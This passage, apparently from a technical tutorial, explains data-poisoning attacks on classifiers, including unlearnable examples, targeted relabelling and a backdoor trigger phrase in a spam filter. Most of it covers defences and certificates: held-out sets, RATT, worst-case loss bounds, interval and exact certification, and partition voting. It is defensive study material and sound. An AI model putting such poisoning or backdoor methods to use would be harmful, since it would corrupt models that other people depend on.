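Researchers still disagree about why. A common explanation is that training tends to choose a simple model from all those that fit the data perfectly. For linear models with more features than examples, gradient descent does choose the solution with the smallest weights. But Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. The classical theorems connect a small sampling gap to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and the researchers know of no theorem that connects it to the simplicity of a single model.

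Networks also do more than memorise when they train on false labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images. When these networks then trained on fresh images, their earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

The small sampling gap observed for networks on ordinary data is not guaranteed on poisoned data. It seems to depend on a match between the solutions that training tends to find and the patterns in the data, and an adversary who supplies part of the data can disturb that match.

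### Training data that networks fit without learning

Experiments on "unlearnable examples" show how large the resulting difference can be. These are training images with alterations too small for people to notice, which leave a network unable to recognise normal images. Researchers developed them to protect personal photographs from unauthorised use in training, so the "adversary" here is the owner of the data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, altered every training image in several benchmarks and left the labels alone. They designed the alterations to bring the training error close to zero. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the clean test accuracies were:

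| Benchmark | Trained on original images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| SVHN (10 classes) | 96.02% | 8.22% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.96% | 14.81% |
| ImageNet subset (100 classes) | 60.42% | 12.20% |

On CIFAR-10, a developer who looked only at the training set would therefore see near-zero error from a network that misclassifies four out of five clean images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the same general pattern in *When Priors Backfire*, with high training accuracy and chance-level accuracy on clean test data.

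The counting correction is still valid here, but it guarantees only that accuracy on the original images is at least zero, because the adversary altered every example (η = 100%).

When only part of the data is altered, the results vary. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) altered half of the CIFAR-10 training set and measured a test accuracy of 69.68%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so adding the altered images made the network less accurate. If the network fitted all its training examples, as such networks usually do, it classified every image in the clean half correctly in both cases. The altered images would then have increased the sampling gap on the clean half from about 9 points to 30. Uniform convergence limits this kind of steering for small hypothesis classes but cannot limit it here.

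*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) found no such harm with a different kind of alteration. A network trained on 40% of the clean data reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in altered form made almost no difference. The paper presents a theorem that unlearnable examples do not interfere with learning from clean data, but the 21-point loss in the 2025 experiment shows that this does not hold for every kind of alteration.

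The effect is also less durable than it appeared from the 2021 figures. Li and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on the altered images. Huang and colleagues' method reduced the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only from 84.10% to 61.82%. Five other existing methods left it between 23.17% and 82.72%. Li and colleagues designed a new method for pretrained networks, which reduced it to 14.40%.

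Simple image processing can also undo much of the protection. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, to the altered images before training. Existing methods then lost much of their effect, but the paper's new method kept the classifier close to random guessing. Overlapping teams at the same university developed the two new methods, and each paper tests its own, so other filters or networks may still defeat them. A developer who does not know which alteration an adversary used cannot rely on pretraining or filtering to remove it.

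### A trusted held-out set

The most reliable remedy is to test the classifier on correctly labelled examples that the adversary never saw and that nobody used for training. As with mail that arrives after training, accuracy on 2,000 such examples is within 3.0 points of expected accuracy, at 95% confidence. So a network that scores 97% on them has an expected accuracy of at least 94.0%, at the same confidence.

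The size of the network does not matter, because the examples had no influence on the outcome of training. Nor does it matter whether the network memorised its training set or how much of that set was poison.

The margin can be narrower for an accurate network. If the network makes 60 mistakes on the 2,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits its expected error to 6.0%, while an exact binomial calculation puts it below 3.9%.

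The trusted examples must be independent draws from the source the claim is about. A trusted set of last year's mail does not measure accuracy on next year's mail if the mail has changed. Labelling mistakes matter less, since each one changes the score by at most one example. If up to 1% of the trusted labels are wrong, the developer can subtract another percentage point from the guarantee.

Reusing a held-out set is a greater risk. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) note in *RATT* that the set's guarantee weakens with each use. If a developer trains 100 networks and picks the one with the highest held-out score, the finite-class formula, applied to those 100 candidates, increases the gap from 3.0 to 4.6 points. If the developer also uses each score to decide how to train the next network, the class has to include every network that any sequence of scores could have led to. The damage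 may be slight in practice, since Garg and colleagues cite studies of large benchmarks that found surprisingly little overfitting of this kind. But a developer who wants a guarantee should keep one held-out set for a single final test.

### A held-out part of the untrusted data

A developer without a trusted set can hold out part of the collected data, but must then apply the counting correction to the held-out score.

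Suppose a company collects 10,000 emails, 500 of which an adversary added, and holds out 2,000 at random. About 100 of these will be poison. If a network trained on the other 8,000 scores 96% on the held-out emails, its predictions differ from 80 of the labels. In the worst case, all 80 differences are on honest emails, so the error on the 1,900 honest held-out emails is at most 4.2%. If expected accuracy is at most 3.1 points below the accuracy on these 1,900 emails, it is at least 92.7%.

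That last step fails if the adversary saw the honest held-out emails before choosing the poison. For instance, the adversary could add correctly labelled copies of 500 honest emails. On average, the random split would hold out 80 of the originals while leaving their copies in the training set, where the network can memorise the labels. The company could find exact copies by searching for duplicates, but has no general way to find poison that helps the network classify the held-out emails in particular.

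Splitting the data by date can help if the adversary could only add emails and did not know in advance what honest mail would arrive. The company trains on the first 8,000 emails and holds out the last 2,000, so the adversary chose all the poison in the training set before the honest held-out emails existed. But all 500 poisoned emails might be among the last 2,000. In that case, with 80 disagreements, the worst-case error on the remaining 1,500 honest emails is 5.3%, and the guarantee falls to about 91%.

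Under replacement, the adversary saw every email, so no split of the stored data restores independence. If 5% of the held-out emails are replacements, a score of 96% still guarantees 91% accuracy on the original versions of the 2,000 held-out emails, but it guarantees nothing about accuracy on fresh mail.

A held-out score close to the training score does not rule out poisoning, because both sets may contain the same poison. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) study this situation in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training defends against evasion attacks by training a model on the most damaging small alteration of each example. Robust accuracy is the share of examples the model labels correctly after such an alteration. Wang, Liu and Gao poisoned both the training and the test images, to imitate a source in which every example is poisoned, and measured the gap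 in robust accuracy between the two sets.

As one attack on CIFAR-100 was strengthened step by step, robust test accuracy fell and the gap on the poisoned data narrowed. A developer who took a narrow gap as a sign of good generalisation would have preferred the models that the attack had damaged most.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. They prove a bound for neural networks that shrinks as the model's expected loss on the poisoned source falls. Poison that is easy to fit lowers this loss, so the model does almost as well on new poisoned images as on the ones it trained on. Bounds based on uniform stability cannot reflect this, because they stay the same whatever the poison does to the data. Both kinds of bound concern the poisoned source and do not cover the difference between poisoned and clean data, which causes the harm.

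### Adding randomly labelled examples

Garg and colleagues adapt the random-label experiment to test a particular network. Their method, RATT (Randomly Assign, Train and Track), requires unlabelled examples but no held-out labels. The developer gives each unlabelled example a random label, adds these examples to the real training set, and trains the network on the combined set. If there are two classes, a network that has learned only the real pattern will match about half of the random labels, while one that has memorised its training data will match many more.

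Let S be the n real examples and R the m randomly labelled ones, with m smaller than n. For two classes, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h, D) ≤ err(h, S) + 1 − 2·err(h, R) + (√2·err(h, R) + 2 + m/(2n)) · √(ln(4/δ)/m).

The last term allows for sampling. The size of the class does not appear in the bound, because the error on R measures how much this network has memorised. If the network matches only half of the random labels, 1 − 2·err(h, R) is zero and the bound is the error on the real examples plus the sampling term. If it matches all of them, the bound is at least 100%, so it is useless.

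The proof has three steps:

1. About half of the random labels are wrong by chance. ERM fits the wrong labels it trained on at least as well as it would fit new wrong labels, apart from sampling error. With two classes, a network that disagrees with a wrong label is right. A high error on the wrong labels in R therefore implies a high expected accuracy.
2. The developer does not know which labels in R are wrong. But the error on R is roughly the average of the error on its correctly labelled half and the error on its wrongly labelled half, so either of these determines the other.
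3. The correctly labelled half of R comes from the same source as S, and training treats the two alike. The error on S is therefore a good estimate of the error on that half.

For example, suppose a company has 10,000 clean emails and adds 2,000 with random labels. The trained filter gets 3% of the clean emails wrong and disagrees with 48% of the random labels. The first part of the bound on its error is 3% + 100% − 2 × 48% = 7%. At 95% confidence, the sampling term adds 13 points, so the expected accuracy is at least 80%. If the company had instead labelled the same 2,000 emails correctly and held them out as a trusted set, the gap would have been 3.0 points.

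The theorem assumes that S is a clean, independent sample, that the unlabelled examples come from the same source, and that the learner performs exact ERM with the 0-1 loss. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent, under a mild stability condition. For deep networks, they have to assume the first step of the proof, which is that the network does no worse on the wrong labels it trained on than on new wrong labels, up to sampling error. They consider this reasonable, and none of their experiments violated the bound.

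The method also depends on when training stops. Deep networks tend to fit true labels before false ones, so there is often a period when the error is low on the real examples but still high on the random ones. If training continues until the network fits the random labels too, the bound becomes useless.

With early stopping, the predictions were fairly close. On a two-class task with film reviews, the method predicted an accuracy of 79.8% for a language model whose true accuracy was 88.04%. On image tasks with ten classes, Garg and colleagues reported predictions without the sampling term, which was 30.7 points at 90% confidence. Subtracting it gives the formal guarantee:

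| Task and network | Prediction without sampling term | After subtracting 30.7 points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 93.1% | 62.4% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8% | 66.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 48.4% | 17.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4% | 45.7% | 88.9% |

The predictions track the test accuracy well, but the guarantees are much weaker. The method also lowers accuracy somewhat. The CIFAR-10 ResNet could have reached 92.3% if it had trained on the clean data alone.

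### If the real labels are poisoned

If the real examples contain poison, the third step of the proof fails, because the error on a poisoned S no longer estimates the error on the correctly labelled half of R. The first two steps still hold, provided that the adversary chose the poison without knowing the random labels or the examples that received them. The developer can ensure that the adversary didn't know the labels by drawing them after data collection closes.

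The result can be badly wrong. If training on a two-class version of the unlearnable images stops when the network has fitted the altered images but not the random labels, its error will be close to zero on the altered images and close to 50% on clean images with random labels. Apart from the sampling term, RATT would predict an accuracy near 100%. But a network that guesses on every clean image would have the same two errors, and its expected accuracy is 50%.

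A limit on η can repair the bound in one case, where the adversary only added examples and chose them without seeing the honest ones. The honest examples and the correctly labelled half of R are then still interchangeable, so the developer can replace the error on S with the counting limit e/(1 − η), where e is the error on all the real examples, and use the number of honest examples for n. In the lottery example, filter A has an error of 4.5% on the 1,000 emails and an expected error of 50% on randomly labelled ones. Without the correction, the main part of the bound is 4.5%, which is below A's true error of 5%. With the correction, the bound is 4.5%/0.9 = 5%, plus the sampling term.

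This repair fails if the adversary saw the honest examples, for the same reason that an untrusted held-out set fails. RATT is therefore most useful to a developer who trusts the labelled data but cannot spare any of it for testing. A developer who suspects poison gains more by having people check the labels of 2,000 fresh examples than by giving those examples random labels.

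## Bounding the damage over all possible attacks

A developer who is still choosing a learning method has no trained classifier to test, but may want to know how inaccurate the classifier could become under any attack within a budget. Testing known attacks can't answer this, because an untried attack may do more harm. ERM's advance guarantee covers every attack. If the class contains a perfect classifier, the error on the honest examples is at most ε, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples. But that guarantee has to hold for the worst possible data, and the damage on a particular dataset may be far smaller. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to compute an approximate bound on the damage for a given dataset and defence.

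As in their norm-based bound, the adversary sees the n clean examples and can only add to them. It also knows the learning method and can add up to εn examples. The defence first discards every example outside a feasible set F, for instance examples that look too unusual for their label. It then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Because ε counts poison relative to the clean data, "30% poison" in their results means 23% of the whole training set is poisoned.

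### Hinge loss

A linear classifier predicts one label if its weighted sum of an item's features is positive and the other if it is negative. The margin is this sum times the correct label, written as +1 or −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), therefore penalises even a right answer if its margin is below 1:

| Margin | Prediction | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 |
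| 0.4 | Right, but narrowly | 0 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | Wrong | 1 | 1.5 |
| −6 | Wrong by a wide margin | 1 | 7 |

The hinge loss is at least 1 on a wrong prediction and at least 0 on a right one, so an average hinge loss of 0.07 guarantees that at most 7% of the predictions are wrong. The actual error rate may be much lower. If one email in 100 has a margin of −6 and the rest have margins above 1, the average loss is 0.07 but the error rate is only 1%.

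Training uses the hinge loss because it is convex in the weights, which means the loss of an average of two weight vectors is never above the average of their losses. Every local minimum of the total loss is therefore a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill ends up near the lowest possible loss. A linear classifier trained on this loss is a support vector machine (SVM).

### From expected loss to a worst case over attacks

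The bound takes four steps.

1. The trained classifier's expected loss is close to its average loss on the n clean examples. This is an assumption.
2. That average is at most the total loss on the clean examples plus the poisoned ones that pass the filter, divided by n. This is exact, because losses are never negative and adding more of them cannot lower the sum.
3. The calculation treats the defence as if it trained on all the clean examples, including those that the filter would discard. This is also an assumption.
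4. Training returns the weights θ with the lowest total loss on its data. So for a given attack the quantity in step 2 is a minimum over θ, and the worst attack gives

M = max over attacks in F of min over θ of (clean loss + poison loss)/n.

If both assumptions hold, M is an approximate upper bound on the expected loss after any attack within the budget, and therefore on the expected error.

The norm-based sampling bound supports the assumption in step 1 as long as the weights cannot grow too long.

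Step 2 is the counting limit for addition, e/(1 − η), with losses in place of mistakes. It is loose when the classifier does not fit the poison, as with filter B in the lottery example, because the sum would include the filter's 100 disagreements with the poison. When the classifier fits the poison closely, the poisoned examples add almost nothing to the sum, so this step loosens the bound only slightly.

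The assumption about the filter is doubtful when the filter is strict. If the filter discards clean but unusual examples, the classifier never learns from them and may do worse on them than calculated. Steinhardt and colleagues mention thresholds that remove 30% of the data, which could include many such examples.

### Swapping the minimum and the maximum

Computing M directly would require training a classifier for every possible attack. Steinhardt and colleagues instead swap the order of the minimum and the maximum, so that the adversary chooses the attack after the weights are fixed. Knowing the weights can only help the adversary, so the swapped value is at least M.

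The swapped value is much easier to compute. Take any weights θ, chosen before the attack. Against fixed weights, each poisoned example adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the adversary does best by repeating whichever example in F has the highest loss. This gives

M ≤ U(θ) = average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any example in F.

The bound applies to the trained classifier even though θ may be a different classifier. Training minimises the total loss, so whatever the adversary adds, the trained classifier's total loss is no higher than θ's. The same argument gives ERM's advance guarantee, with the perfect classifier in place of θ.

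For example, suppose an adversary adds 500 emails to 9,500 clean ones, so ε is 5.26%. Suppose also that some weights θ have an average clean loss of 0.04, and that no email that passes the filter has a loss above 1.2. Then U(θ) is 0.04 + 0.0526 × 1.2 = 0.103. If the two assumptions hold, no attack within the budget can push the expected error much above 10.3%. Without a filter, the highest possible loss might be 4, and the bound would be 25%.

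Every choice of θ gives a valid upper bound U on M, so the developer looks for the θ with the lowest U. That θ may fit the clean data slightly less well than possible but have a lower loss on the worst example that can pass the filter. Because U is convex, a computer can minimise it efficiently if it can find that worst example for any given θ.

The same computation also produces a specific attack. Training on the clean data plus this attack gives a total loss that is at most M when divided by n, because M is the maximum over all attacks. M therefore lies between this value and the lowest U found, and the difference between these two bounds is the duality gap. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that for a fixed filter and a convex loss, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned examples grows.

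A small gap shows the computed bound on M is nearly exact, so neither more computing time nor a stronger attack could change it much. It does not test the two assumptions about how M relates to the expected loss. A large gap means the bound is loose, the attack is weak, or both.

### Results on images and text

In the experiments, the filter discarded an example that lay too far from the centre of its labelled class, which is the average of all the examples in that class. It measured either total distance or distance along the line between the two centres. The main version was an "oracle" that used the true centres. Nobody could build this filter in practice, but a dataset that is vulnerable even with it is unlikely to be safe with a real one.

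The MNIST-1-7 dataset has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish has 1,800 images of dogs and fish. IMDB has 25,000 reviews, which the classifier has to label as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Centres used by the filter | Added poison (ε) | Test error without poison | Highest test error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
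| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified error at 30% poison was 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. ERM's advance guarantee for the same budget is 30%. The certified errors are much lower because the two classes lie far apart in these datasets and the filter leaves the adversary few harmful examples to add. These results are consistent with the proof that no deterministic learner can beat ERM's guarantee in general, since that proof uses a source built to be as ambiguous as possible.

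On both image datasets, the duality gap was close to zero. The difference between the certified 7% or 10% and the observed 4% must therefore come from the other steps, such as using the hinge loss to bound the number of mistakes. Two simpler attacks did clearly less damage than the computed attack, so a developer who tested the defence only against them would have overestimated the defence.

The certified figures do not account for sampling error, which could be large for Dogfish. With 1,800 examples, the norm-based bound at 95% confidence allows a gap of 0.076ρR, where ρ is the maximum length of the weight vector and R is the maximum length of the inputs. If ρR is above about 1.3, this gap alone exceeds the certified loss.

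On IMDB, 750 added reviews nearly doubled the test error, although all of them passed the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 distinct words used as features. Most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so they give the adversary more room inside the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. Enron, a set of 4,137 emails for training spam filters, was also much easier to attack than the images.

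The damage on IMDB is also larger than one would expect from counting mistakes. If training minimised the number of mistakes, 750 added reviews could raise the error on the clean training reviews by at most 3 points above that of the best candidate. Training on the hinge loss has no such limit, because one poisoned review with a very high loss can outweigh many clean reviews with low losses. The 11-point rise is in test error, so part of it may come from a wider sampling gap.

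For both text datasets, the upper bound was far above the damage that the attacks achieved. The bound allowed fractional word counts, which real text cannot have, and the search for valid attacks was only approximate. The true worst case therefore lies within a wide range, but on IMDB it is at least the 23% that an attack reached.

### Filters estimated from poisoned data

A real defence has to estimate the class centres from training data that includes the poison. An adversary can therefore shift the estimated centres, which moves the boundary of the feasible set, until the filter accepts examples that the oracle would have rejected. On MNIST-1-7, this raised the highest error found from at most 4% to 40% with the same data and budget.

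For small budgets, the estimated centres are still good enough. With at most 5% poison, the worst-case training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, so the classifier would misclassify at most 12% of the clean training images. Results for Dogfish were similar.

These bounds are less reliable than those for a fixed filter. Each poisoned example now affects which others pass the filter, so the adversary's best choice is no longer a single repeated example. The proof that the duality gap vanishes also no longer applies. Steinhardt and colleagues used random sampling to search for part of the worst case, so they may have missed it and computed a bound that is slightly too low.

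### The need for clean data and a convex loss

Computing U requires the clean examples, which a developer cannot pick out of a training set that may be poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to assess defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed classifier. A developer who ran it on poisoned data would learn only how far the loss on that data could rise if more poison were added.

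The loss must also be convex, because the argument depends on training finding the weights with the lowest total loss. The loss of a neural network generally has many local minima, and an adversary might cause training to end in a poor one. The classifier's total loss could then be higher than that of θ, and U(θ) would no longer be a bound.

### Following the training of a neural network

Later certificates avoid the second problem by analysing the steps of training instead of assuming that training succeeds. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute an interval for each network parameter that contains every value training could produce under any attack within the budget.

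The intervals start with zero width because the adversary does not control the initial parameters. At each training step, the algorithm bounds the smallest and largest update that the adversary could cause and widens the intervals to match. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.5 and each step uses a batch of 100 examples. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the batch's average gradient from the parameter. If the average gradient on the clean batch is 0.2, the parameter moves to 0.48 without an attack. If training limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, replacing one example changes the average by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002. The interval after the first step is therefore 0.478 to 0.482.

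In the next step, the gradients of honest examples are uncertain too, because they depend on parameters that the adversary may already have shifted. The intervals keep widening during training. If the adversary can insert arbitrary examples, training has to limit the gradients in this way, because otherwise a single example could move a parameter by any amount. The limit is unnecessary if the adversary can only make small changes to existing examples.

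After training, the algorithm checks whether every combination of parameter values within the intervals gives the correct label for each test example. The certified accuracy is the share of test examples that pass, and no attack within the budget can push the accuracy on that test set below it.

The budget limits the number of poisoned examples *per batch*. If at most n examples in the whole dataset are poisoned, no batch can contain more than n, so the guarantee also covers that case. A developer can sometimes justify a smaller limit if the adversary does not know the order of the data. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the order is random, a batch of 10,000 contains 100 poisoned examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. A limit of 140 per batch would then hold with high probability.

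The intervals are often much wider than necessary because the algorithm assumes the worst case for each parameter separately. The poisoned data that pushes one parameter furthest is unlikely to do the same to all the others. The excess width grows with each training step and with the depth of the network. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Their main experiments used at most three passes and batches of 6,000 to 60,000 examples.

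Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to classify retinal scans as normal or abnormal, leaving out the rarest kind of abnormality. They then added scans of that kind and retrained only the network's dense layer, with 3,000 of the new scans in every batch of 6,000. An adversary would have to mislabel about 600 of the new scans per batch to reduce the certified accuracy to the network's accuracy before retraining. If fewer are mislabeled, retraining provably improves accuracy on the test set even in the worst case.

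A limit on the size of the changes can matter more than a limit on their number. In an experiment on predicting household electricity use, the method gave a meaningful bound on the prediction error even when the adversary could alter every training example, because each alteration was small. Flipping a label is a larger change, and in a simple two-class test, allowing 5 flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples.

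The guarantees were weaker for problems with many classes. On MNIST with all ten digits, a method that has 3,000 separately trained models vote on each prediction gave a stronger guarantee than the interval method at every number of flipped labels. But training those models would take about 20 hours, whereas the interval method needs a few seconds. In most experiments, the interval method was not much slower than ordinary training, though on the retina scans each step took almost ten times as long.

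### Starting from data that may already be poisoned

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and distinguishes two guarantees. A prediction is *certified correct* if every model that training could have produced gives the true label. It is *certified stable* if all of these models give the same label, whether or not that label is true.

Stability certificates can be useful even without clean training data, provided the adversary replaced examples. Suppose the adversary replaced at most n examples, and the developer computes the intervals from the poisoned set with a budget of n replacements. Undoing the attack would also take at most n replacements, so the original set is among those the certificate covers. A stable prediction is therefore the one the model would have made without the attack. The developer still needs clean test labels to measure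 how often stable predictions are correct.

This comparison assumes that both training runs start from the same initial parameters, use the same settings and process the examples in the same order. Sosnin and colleagues make these assumptions throughout. Dropping them makes the computation slower and the bounds looser.

### How much the intervals overestimate

To measure how loose their intervals were, Sosnin and colleagues used a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. They trained a 10-parameter classifier on 128 points in two classes, with an adversary who could flip one label. An exact description of training contains products of unknown quantities, such as weights and inputs, and yes-or-no choices, such as whether the adversary flips a given label. A solver can keep both as they are or replace either with looser constraints.

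| Method | Total width of the 10 intervals | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Both loosened | 207.7 | 157 |
| Products exact, choices loosened | 201.9 | 33,157 |
| Choices exact, products loosened | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Both exact | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The step-by-step intervals were 22 times as wide as the exact ones. Keeping the yes-or-no choices exact accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When a solver allows fractional values for these choices, the adversary can in effect partly flip many labels instead of fully flipping one. Keeping only the products exact took far longer and barely narrowed the intervals.

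When the attacker could flip only one of 128 labels, Sosnin and colleagues could also retrain the classifier for every possible attack. Some flip reached each end of each parameter's exact interval, so the intervals could not be narrower. A few predictions that no flip could change still went uncertified, because the intervals allow all ten parameters to reach their limits at once, and no single flip does this.

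### Exact certificates for small models

A certification method is sound if it never issues a false certificate, and complete if it certifies everything that is true. All the interval methods are sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a method that is both sound and complete. The method puts the adversary's choices, every training step and the evaluation on the test set into a single optimisation problem. The solver needs limits on the quantities in this problem, which the earlier interval methods can provide. Loose limits slow the solver down, but its answer is exact if it finishes.

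While the solver runs, it tracks the damage from the worst attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage from any attack. These values bound the worst-case damage from below and above, like the two sides of the duality gap. When they are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a sound certificate.

So far this works only for very small problems. The experiments used linear models, at most 320 training examples, and a limit of one hour per problem. On a two-class problem with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver proved the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The earlier incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all these settings, because they need much larger datasets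 to give useful bounds.

For the dataset with 320 examples, the researchers chose a different target, the average loss during training. An adversary who could shift 50 of the training values made this loss oscillate instead of settling. This result bounds the damage to training, but it can't be converted into a bound on expected accuracy.

### From the test set to fresh data

A certified accuracy still applies to a particular test set. The allowance for a single classifier is enough to extend it to fresh data, without a bound for every model that an attack could produce, like the one for all candidates in a class.

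Consider the model with the highest expected error among all those that attacks within the budget could produce. If the test examples are clean, independent draws not used in training, they don't affect which model this is. Hoeffding's inequality for a single classifier then applies, so this model's error on the test set is probably not much below its expected error. The certified worst-case error on the test set is at least as high as this model's error there. The certified error plus the sampling gap therefore bounds the expected error of every model that such attacks could produce.

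With 2,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the gap is 3.0 points, so a certified accuracy of 90% guarantees an expected accuracy of at least 87% after any attack within the budget. With only 40 test examples, as in the exact experiment, the gap is 21 points. The guarantee holds even if the adversary saw the test examples before choosing the poison, because it covers the worst model the adversary could have produced.

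## Guarantees for individual predictions

Expected accuracy is an average over all the mail a company receives, so it can be high even if a particular email, or a rare kind of email, is certain to get the wrong label. An adversary who wants a single fake invoice to reach an accountant doesn't need to lower the filter's overall accuracy.

### Errors that an average hides

A targeted attack aims at one test case that the adversary knows in advance. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest training labels an adversary would have to change before a linear classifier could fit every label and still classify a particular handwritten "0" as a "4". Two labels out of thousands were enough. The resulting classifier agrees with the whole poisoned training set and with all but two of the original labels, so its training-set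 accuracy does not reveal the attack.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) attacked four kinds of model and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest that models which memorise their data are easier to mislead about a single case. Two common precautions against overfitting did not help.

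A backdoor attack targets every input that contains a trigger, such as the nonsense phrase in the earlier spam example. That spam filter can have 100% accuracy on both the training set and ordinary mail, but it misclassifies every scam that contains the phrase.

A claim about expected accuracy has to name the distribution it refers to. A mail classifier with a backdoor has one expected accuracy on ordinary mail and another on the same mail with the trigger inserted and the correct labels kept. The adversary controls what proportion of future mail contains the trigger, so the figure for ordinary mail cannot be used for both.

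In a targeted attack, the test example may still come from the ordinary source, but the training set now depends on it. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) measures the damage by *adversarial risk*, the probability that some attack within the budget would make the classifier get a fresh example wrong. The adversary may use a different attack for each example.

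The difference can be large. Suppose a company receives 20 kinds of mail, each 5% of the total, and the candidate filters include every way of labelling the 20 kinds. A training set of 1,000 emails has 50 of each kind, so an adversary who relabels 26 of them can reverse the label that ERM gives to any one kind. If the adversary has to choose one attack for all future mail, expected accuracy falls to 95%. If it can choose the attack after seeing which email it needs to get through, it succeeds every time, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

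Hanneke and colleagues also show that adversarial risk is at most the classifier's error without an attack plus the share of predictions that some attack could change. A developer can bound this share without knowing the correct labels, by computing a certificate for each prediction. If a filter trained on clean data has an error of 3% and attacks could change 10% of its predictions, its adversarial risk is at most 13%.

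### Voting by separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such certificates by limiting how many models a poisoned example can reach. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
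3. For a new input, each model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

The fixed rule that assigns each example to a part must depend only on the example itself, so that adding or deleting one example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote. If the rule used the example's position in the file, deleting the first email could move every later email to a different part and change all the models.

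Suppose that 250 models vote on an email and "spam" wins by 180 to 70. Each changed vote reduces the lead of 110 by two. After 54 changes, "spam" still wins by at least 126 to 124. After 55, the vote could be tied at 125. The prediction therefore survives any 54 additions or deletions, and a 55th if ties go to "spam". In general, if the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the prediction survives (a − b)/2 changes if the winning label also wins ties and (a − b − 1)/2 if it loses them, both rounded down.

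Replacing an email means deleting one and adding another, which may affect two different parts. Therefore, 27 replacements cannot change the outcome of the 180 to 70 vote.

The guarantee makes no assumption about how the models work, so they can be neural networks. But training on the same part must always produce the same model, whatever the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix the random seed. The models also must not share anything computed from the full training set. If all 250 filters used a vocabulary drawn from all the emails, one poisoned email could affect every vote. Levine and Feizi had to correct a small problem of this kind in the training code they adapted, which scaled images by constants computed from the whole dataset.

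As with the stability certificates from analysing training, the result holds in reverse. If the training set already contains poison, undoing up to 54 changes would not change the predicted label, though that label may have been wrong from the start.

The certificates also cover backdoors if the trigger does not fool models trained on unpoisoned data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states. If the vote on a scam containing the nonsense phrase is certified, models trained on unpoisoned data would have given the same vote, which is correct if the phrase alone does not confuse them.

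### From certified accuracy to expected accuracy

To use these certificates to estimate accuracy on future mail, a developer needs a clean, labelled test set that was not used in training. Certified accuracy for a budget of r changes is the share of test examples for which the vote is correct and guaranteed to stay correct after r changes.

Suppose the developer trains 250 models on 10,000 clean emails and tests them on another 2,000. For 1,700 of these, the vote is correct and is guaranteed to stay correct if an adversary adds or deletes up to 50 training emails, so the certified accuracy is 85%. The sampling gap is again 3.0 points, so with 95% confidence the vote would label at least 82.0% of fresh emails correctly after any such attack. This holds even if the adversary sees each email first and prepares a separate attack for it.

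The calculation does not use training-set accuracy, so the guarantee stays the same even if each model perfectly fits all of its 40 or so emails, including any poisoned ones.

If someone who saw the test emails may already have poisoned the training set, the developer should count only correct predictions that stay the same under any 2r changes to that set. The actual training set is at most r changes from the clean one, and so is the result of any other attack within the budget, so the two are at most 2r changes apart. A prediction that stays the same under any 2r changes to the actual set therefore stays the same under every attack on the clean set. Whether a prediction stays the same under every such attack depends only on the clean set and the email, so the same sampling gap applies.

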